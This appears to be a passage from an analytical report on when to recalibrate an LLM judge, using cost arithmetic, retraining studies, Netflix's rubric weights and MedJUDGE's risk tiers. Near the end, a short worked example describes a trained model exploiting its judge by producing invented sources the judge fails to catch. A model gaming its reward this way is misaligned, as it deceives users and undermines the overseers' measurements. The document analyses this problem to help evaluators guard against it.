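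If a judge grades 50,000 items and 5% should fail, 2,500 of them are bad. Each percentage point of the miss rate then adds 25 false passes, which cost $1,000 if a false pass costs $40. A recalibration that costs $20,000 therefore pays only if it lowers the miss rate by more than 20 points, say from 35% to below 15%. If a false pass costs $4,000, the threshold drops to 0.2 points, or five false passes.

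The table shows the threshold for other values, with *N* and *K* unchanged.

| Share of items that fail | False pass costs $40 | False pass costs $400 | False pass costs $4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 1% | Never pays | 10 points | 1 point |

The threshold rises as the product improves, because there are fewer bad items to catch. With a 1% failure rate and a cost of $40 per missed bad item, the 500 bad items could cost at most $20,000, so recalibration wouldn't pay for itself even if the judge missed them all.

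The case for recalibrating depends on the improvement the team can expect, not on how far the judge is from perfect. On the Netflix criterion where the original rubric was already close to its maximum, *m* − *m*′ was near zero, so more tuning would not have been justified however harmful a false pass was.

Each possible change to the judge also has its own *K* and *m*′. In the $40 example, a prompt edit that costs $2,000 and lowers the miss rate by 5 points nets $3,000. Switching to a better model, which costs $20,000 and lowers the miss rate by 25 points, nets $5,000. A team that evaluated only the prompt edit would miss the better option.

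### How long a recalibration lasts

The threshold depends heavily on *N*. If the 50,000 items are a month's output and the team switches to weekly reviews, *N* falls to 12,500 and the threshold rises from 20 points to 80, although the errors are just as harmful. The formula then counts only one week of the recalibration's benefit, which may last much longer. If the new rubric would stay useful for a year, *N* is 600,000 and the threshold is 1.7 points.

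A better choice for *N* is the number of items the judge will evaluate before it would be changed anyway. A team that plans to replace its judge model next month should count only the items evaluated before then.

Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, tested a short-sighted retraining rule and a better one on ordinary classifiers. The short-sighted rule, Markov, retrains a model when the cost of its extra errors in the current batch of data exceeds the cost of retraining, which is the formula above with *N* set to one batch. They compared Markov with the best possible schedule, calculated afterwards from the full data. With random forests, Markov retrained less often than the best schedule on all nine data streams.

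Their own method, CARA-T, also uses a threshold on the cost of extra errors, but chooses the value that would have given the lowest total cost on an earlier part of the stream. It came closer to the best schedule than Markov did on eight of the nine streams, but on only five with logistic regression. A team with a year of stored labels could set a judge's threshold the same way, by replaying the year with several candidate values.

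Like the formula, CARA-T counts only extra errors. It subtracts the errors the model would have made on its training data, because retraining can't be expected to remove those.

### Cost-based rules for retraining other models

A rule that detects change without considering costs can retrain far too often. On a stream of Australian electricity prices, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis found that ADWIN, a widely used drift detector, retrained the random forest 20 times on average, compared with 2.4 times for the best schedule. Compared with that schedule, ADWIN's total cost was nearly four times as high, while CARA-T's was only 8% higher.

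*When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) divides the cost of retraining by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. For bad items in the $40 example, this ratio is $20,000 / $100,000, or 0.2, the same as the 20-point threshold. The paper's method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and of possible future ones, then adds up the costs over the remaining periods. It retrains if a pessimistic estimate of the total (the 95th percentile) is lower with retraining than without.

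The method had the lowest total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on the seventh. The table shows the average number of retrainings on electricity prices at a low and a high cost ratio.

| Method | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Best schedule, known afterwards | 5.6 | 0 |
| Regol and colleagues' forecast | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| ADWIN, strict setting | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ADWIN retrained too rarely when retraining was cheap and too often when it was expensive. The forecasting method adjusted how often it retrained in the right direction, but it still retrained too rarely at the low ratio.

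Noise can trigger a threshold set too close to the normal error rate. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) gave each policy a limited number of retrainings, and an error threshold used most of them before anything had changed. In the synthetic tests, the threshold was 27% and the normal error rate was 23.8%. Each measurement covered 200 predictions, so its standard error was about 3 points, almost as large as the gap between the two rates. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, as an LLM judge does, periodic retraining beat both the error threshold and the drift detector ADWIN after abrupt and gradual changes. The two triggers did better only when the data switched back and forth between two states.

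Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback*, added two cheaper alternatives to retraining. By default, alerting a person costs 5% as much as retraining, and returning to the previous model costs 20%. A policy with all three responses sometimes did meaningfully worse than simpler ones, contrary to their prediction. When retraining was cheap, policies with frequent retraining did better. At higher costs, the three-response policy beat periodic retraining, detector-triggered retraining and doing nothing on four of 13 streams, each within a limited range of costs. It had mixed results against another policy that considered costs.

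An inexpensive review of a judge can be worthwhile even when it is unlikely to find a fault. Suppose a review costs $1,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would cost $20,000 to repair, with the repair saving $40,000. The expected gain before paying for the review is $2,000, twice what the review costs. The threshold for investigating a problem can therefore be much lower than the threshold for changing the judge.

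None of these studies tested an LLM judge, and the rules would probably work less well for one. The studies had labels for whole data streams, though sometimes after a delay, while a team checking a judge has labels for only a small sample. Retraining a classifier on recent data usually helps if the data have changed, but a new rubric may not help at all, so *m*′ is harder to predict for a judge.

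### When the threshold is too small to measure

A 20-point rise in the miss rate is easy to detect. If the usual miss rate is 10%, a sample of 100 bad items measures it with a standard error of 3 points, so a threshold 20 points above the usual rate is more than six standard errors away. The same sample is far too small for a threshold of 0.2 points. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take about 90,000 labelled bad items, but only 2,500 will occur before the next review.

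One response is to act without waiting for firm evidence. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when

probability of a shift > cost of retraining / cost of missing the shift.

Suppose a provider updates the judge's model, and the team fears that the miss rate has risen by 40 points. If a false pass costs $40, missing that shift would cost $40,000, so the team should recalibrate if the probability of a shift is above 50%. If a false pass costs $4,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%. A statistical test that requires strong evidence of a change would be far too slow in the second case. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* also suggests assuming a higher probability of a shift around known events such as product launches.

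This works for large, sudden changes that a recalibration can fix. It doesn't help a team decide whether a new rubric has lowered the miss rate by 0.2 points, because a sample too small to detect the problem is also too small to confirm the fix. A team that recalibrated whenever it suspected a problem could easily make the judge worse without noticing.

At such stakes, having people review items is often a better use of money. Suppose the judge misses 10% of bad items and rejects 10% of good ones. Of the 50,000 items, it passes 42,750 good ones and 250 bad ones. If reviewing an item costs $5 and the reviewers catch 80% of the bad ones, reviewing everything the judge passed costs $215,000 and prevents 200 false passes. That is $1,075 for each one prevented, so the review saves money if a false pass costs $4,000 but not if it costs $40.

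The review can cost much less if the judge tends to be less confident in the passes it gets wrong. If 80% of the false passes are among the tenth of passes it is least confident in, reviewing only that tenth costs $21,500 and prevents 160 false passes, at about $134 each. The other 90 still reach users. Reviewing the remaining passes would cost another $193,500 and prevent only 40 more, at about $4,840 each, which exceeds the $4,000 cost of a false pass. The team should extend the review only if it can find another group of passes with an above-average share of false passes.

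### The cost of rejecting good items

Rejecting a good item has a cost too. If *d* is the cost of a false fail, *r* the share of good items that the judge rejects and *r*′ that share after recalibration, the rule becomes

*N* × [*f* × *c* × (*m* − *m*′) + (1 − *f*) × *d* × (*r* − *r*′)] > *K*

Suppose a new rubric in the $40 example would lower the miss rate by 25 points but reject an additional 10% of the good items. It would prevent 625 false passes, saving $25,000, and cause 4,750 false fails. If each false fail costs 50 cents because the system simply writes another text, the net saving is about $22,600, which exceeds the $20,000 cost of the change. If each false fail costs $5, the net saving is only $1,250.

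Good items outnumber bad ones by 19 to 1 here, so the total cost of false fails can be high even when each one is cheap. Once a false fail costs more than about $2.11, a one-percentage-point change in the false-fail rate affects total cost more than the same change in the miss rate.

The same arithmetic shows what Netflix's triple weight on fail-recall implies. The weight doesn't mean that showing a bad text is three times as harmful as rejecting a good one, because recall is a share of each group and the groups differ in size. If the aim is to minimize the total cost of errors, a weight of 3 to 1 corresponds to these cost ratios:

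| Share of texts that fail | Cost of a false pass relative to a false fail |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 times |
| 20% | 12 times |
| 5% | 57 times |

The true ratios would be somewhat higher, because the score also rewards rejecting a bad text for the right reason, and this happens more often as fail-recall rises. Kong and colleagues explain why missing a bad text is worse than rejecting a good one, but they don't derive the number 3.

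For Netflix, passing a bad text plausibly does much more harm than dropping a good one. The whole pipeline costs a few thousand dollars a week to run for hundreds of thousands of texts, so dropping a good text wastes roughly a cent, including retries, and loses a chance to help someone choose a film. Many people can see the same false pass, because the system writes its texts for titles, not for individual members. A bad text for a popular film therefore does more harm than one for an obscure documentary, and a team could reflect this by weighting each false pass by its number of viewers.

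Netflix uses the triple weight only to choose between rubrics. Its weekly drift alert applies the same limit of two standard deviations to fail-recall and pass-recall, so a judge that starts rejecting good texts can trigger it as easily as one that starts passing bad ones. If false passes are worse, the alert should be more sensitive to a fall in fail-recall.

### MedJUDGE's risk tiers

Li and colleagues adjust MedJUDGE's requirements to the stakes by sorting uses into three tiers.

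| | Tier A, low risk | Tier B, moderate risk | Tier C, high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Summarizing research literature | Checking clinical notes | Medication safety alerts |
| Effect on patients | None directly | Indirect, and a person must verify the output | Can directly influence care |
| Monitoring | Fix the model version and log dates | Recalibrate quarterly | Monitor continuously, with fixed reference cases |
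| Limit on system error | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| If error exceeds the limit | Report it | Use more varied judges, shorten the chain or add human checks | Redesign, with human checks of all safety-critical outputs |

System error is the error rate of the whole arrangement of judges. A single judge that is wrong 15% of the time meets only the tier A limit. By the framework's formulas, a majority vote of three such judges is wrong about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, which is low enough for tier B. If the judges come from the same model family and tend to make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong about 11% of the time, which is too high for tier B.

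The limits tighten much less than the likely harm increases. The tier C limit is six times as strict as the tier A limit, which in the cost formula fits an error that does six times as much harm, all else being equal. But a missed medication error can injure a patient, which is surely more than six times as bad as a mistake in a literature summary. None of the three limits reflects an estimate of harm, because the 30% figure came from physicians' disagreement and the other two are tighter versions of it.

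The required actions fit the cost argument better. In tier C, the framework requires people to check safety-critical outputs, which is also the better choice under the formula when the threshold becomes too small to measure. But this rule makes the checks mandatory only if the estimated error exceeds 5%, and a judge with 4% error could still miss most of the dangerous cases if they were rare.

The framework's main text doesn't vary the 15% override trigger by tier, so a hospital could wait until the override rate reaches 15% before reviewing a judge, whether it grades literature summaries or checks drug doses. In tier B, quarterly recalibration changes a judge even if nothing is wrong with it. Checking the judge every quarter and recalibrating it only if the expected benefit justifies the change would take less work and be less likely to make a good judge worse.

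### Four uses of a judge

In a research comparison, the harm comes from choosing the wrong system, which a single false pass usually won't cause. In the earlier example of a chatbot whose mistakes became more fluent, the lenient judge passed 60% of the new version's bad answers and 50% of the old one's. If humans would pass 78% of the new version's answers and 80% of the old one's, the judge would pass 86.3% and 85%, and so would rank the worse version higher.

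The threshold should therefore apply to the difference between the two miss rates. When about 20% of answers fail, a 10-point difference in miss rates shifts the measured gap between the systems by about 2 points. That error is too large for a researcher who needs to detect a 2-point gap, but a researcher comparing systems that are 15 points apart can ignore it.

Suppose a release gate ships a new version only if the judge passes at least 95% of its answers. If the judge accepts every good answer but also passes 30% of bad ones, a version with a true pass rate of 93% would score 95.1% and ship. To block it, the judge would have to pass less than about 29% of the bad answers. If the judge still passed 30% of bad answers but also rejected 4% of good ones, a version with a true pass rate of 97% would score 94%, and the team would delay a good release. The team can set limits on both error rates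 by deciding which versions the gate must block and which it must let through.

Safety evaluations have high stakes but often few items. If a laboratory tests a model on 2,000 dangerous requests and an expert review costs $50 per answer, reading every answer costs $100,000. That can be worth paying to avoid releasing a model that gives dangerous help. The laboratory could then use the judge only to order the answers for the experts, and the final result would not need a recalibration threshold. If the laboratory runs the evaluation too often for this, experts can read every answer that the judge marks as a failure and as many of the doubtful passes as the budget allows.

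Laboratories publish results of such evaluations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. To assess a result that depends on an LLM judge, a reader would need the judge's fail-recall, the number of human-failed answers used to calculate it, and the fail-recall below which the laboratory would have recalibrated the judge. We have not checked whether the system cards published in 2026 give these figures.

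A training reward is the most difficult case, because the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are bad at first, and one in five of these contains an invented source. The judge misses 90% of the answers with invented sources and 5% of the other bad answers, so it misses 22% of bad answers overall. If training rewards invented sources until they appear in 20% of all answers, while other bad answers fall to 1%, the same judge will miss 86% of bad answers. The bad answers it passes will rise from about 1% to 18% of all answers.

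Li and colleagues warn about this kind of exploitation and add that a model can't learn to avoid errors the judge doesn't detect. Three of the 49 healthcare studies they reviewed used a judge to guide training. In the example above, an anchor set made before training would show no change, so the team has to label fresh answers during training. If possible, it should also repair the judge before training starts, because *K* for a later repair includes the cost of repeating the training.

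Kong and colleagues suggest a further safeguard for using their judge as a reward. Training would hold each mandatory criterion at a required level and improve only the softer ones, instead of combining them all into one weighted score. The model then couldn't make up for misleading text with better style. This protects only against faults that the judge can detect.

### The objection that the costs are guesses

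Few teams know what a false pass costs, so a formula that relies on a guess at that cost can look more scientific than it is. Netflix can't easily put a price on a member's loss of trust, and any figure for a missed diagnosis will be controversial. The threshold is inversely proportional to the cost, so a guess that is a third of the true cost makes the threshold three times too high.

But a fixed threshold also implies a cost per false pass, which a team that adopts one has probably never considered. On a product with a 5% failure rate, the judge that misses 10% of bad items and rejects 10% of good ones disagrees with human raters 10% of the time. If it began to pass every bad item, its disagreement rate would rise only to 14.5%, so a 15% threshold would not trigger recalibration. For the team with 50,000 items and a $20,000 recalibration, ignoring the 2,250 extra false passes makes sense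 only if each costs less than about $9.

The team often doesn't need an exact figure for the cost of a false pass. If recalibration would lower the miss rate by 8 points, it would prevent 200 false passes, so it pays for itself if each one costs more than $100. People who can't name the exact cost may still agree that it is well above or well below $100.

The comparison doesn't have to be in money. In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's approach, the system's administrator chooses how many wrong predictions are equivalent to one retraining. For a judge, the team can similarly decide how many false passes it would accept to avoid one recalibration. If it chooses 500, the threshold is 20 points, the same as in the original example.

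Some evidence suggests that a rough guess at the cost ratio is good enough. When Regol and colleagues gave their method the wrong ratio on one dataset, the ratio had to be far off before total cost rose by more than 1%. However, the choice of method made little difference on that dataset. ADWIN, which ignores costs, did only about 1% worse than their method there in the main comparison. When the ratio was wrong, overestimating the relative cost of retraining did more harm than underestimating it, which is a reason to choose the lower threshold when in doubt.

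A team can also adjust its guess to get the answer it wants. If the break-even cost turns out to be $100, people who want to avoid recalibrating can decide that a false pass costs $80. The team should record its values for *c*, *d*, *K* and *N* before it labels the sample, just as it would with a fixed threshold. Someone who isn't responsible for the release should approve them.
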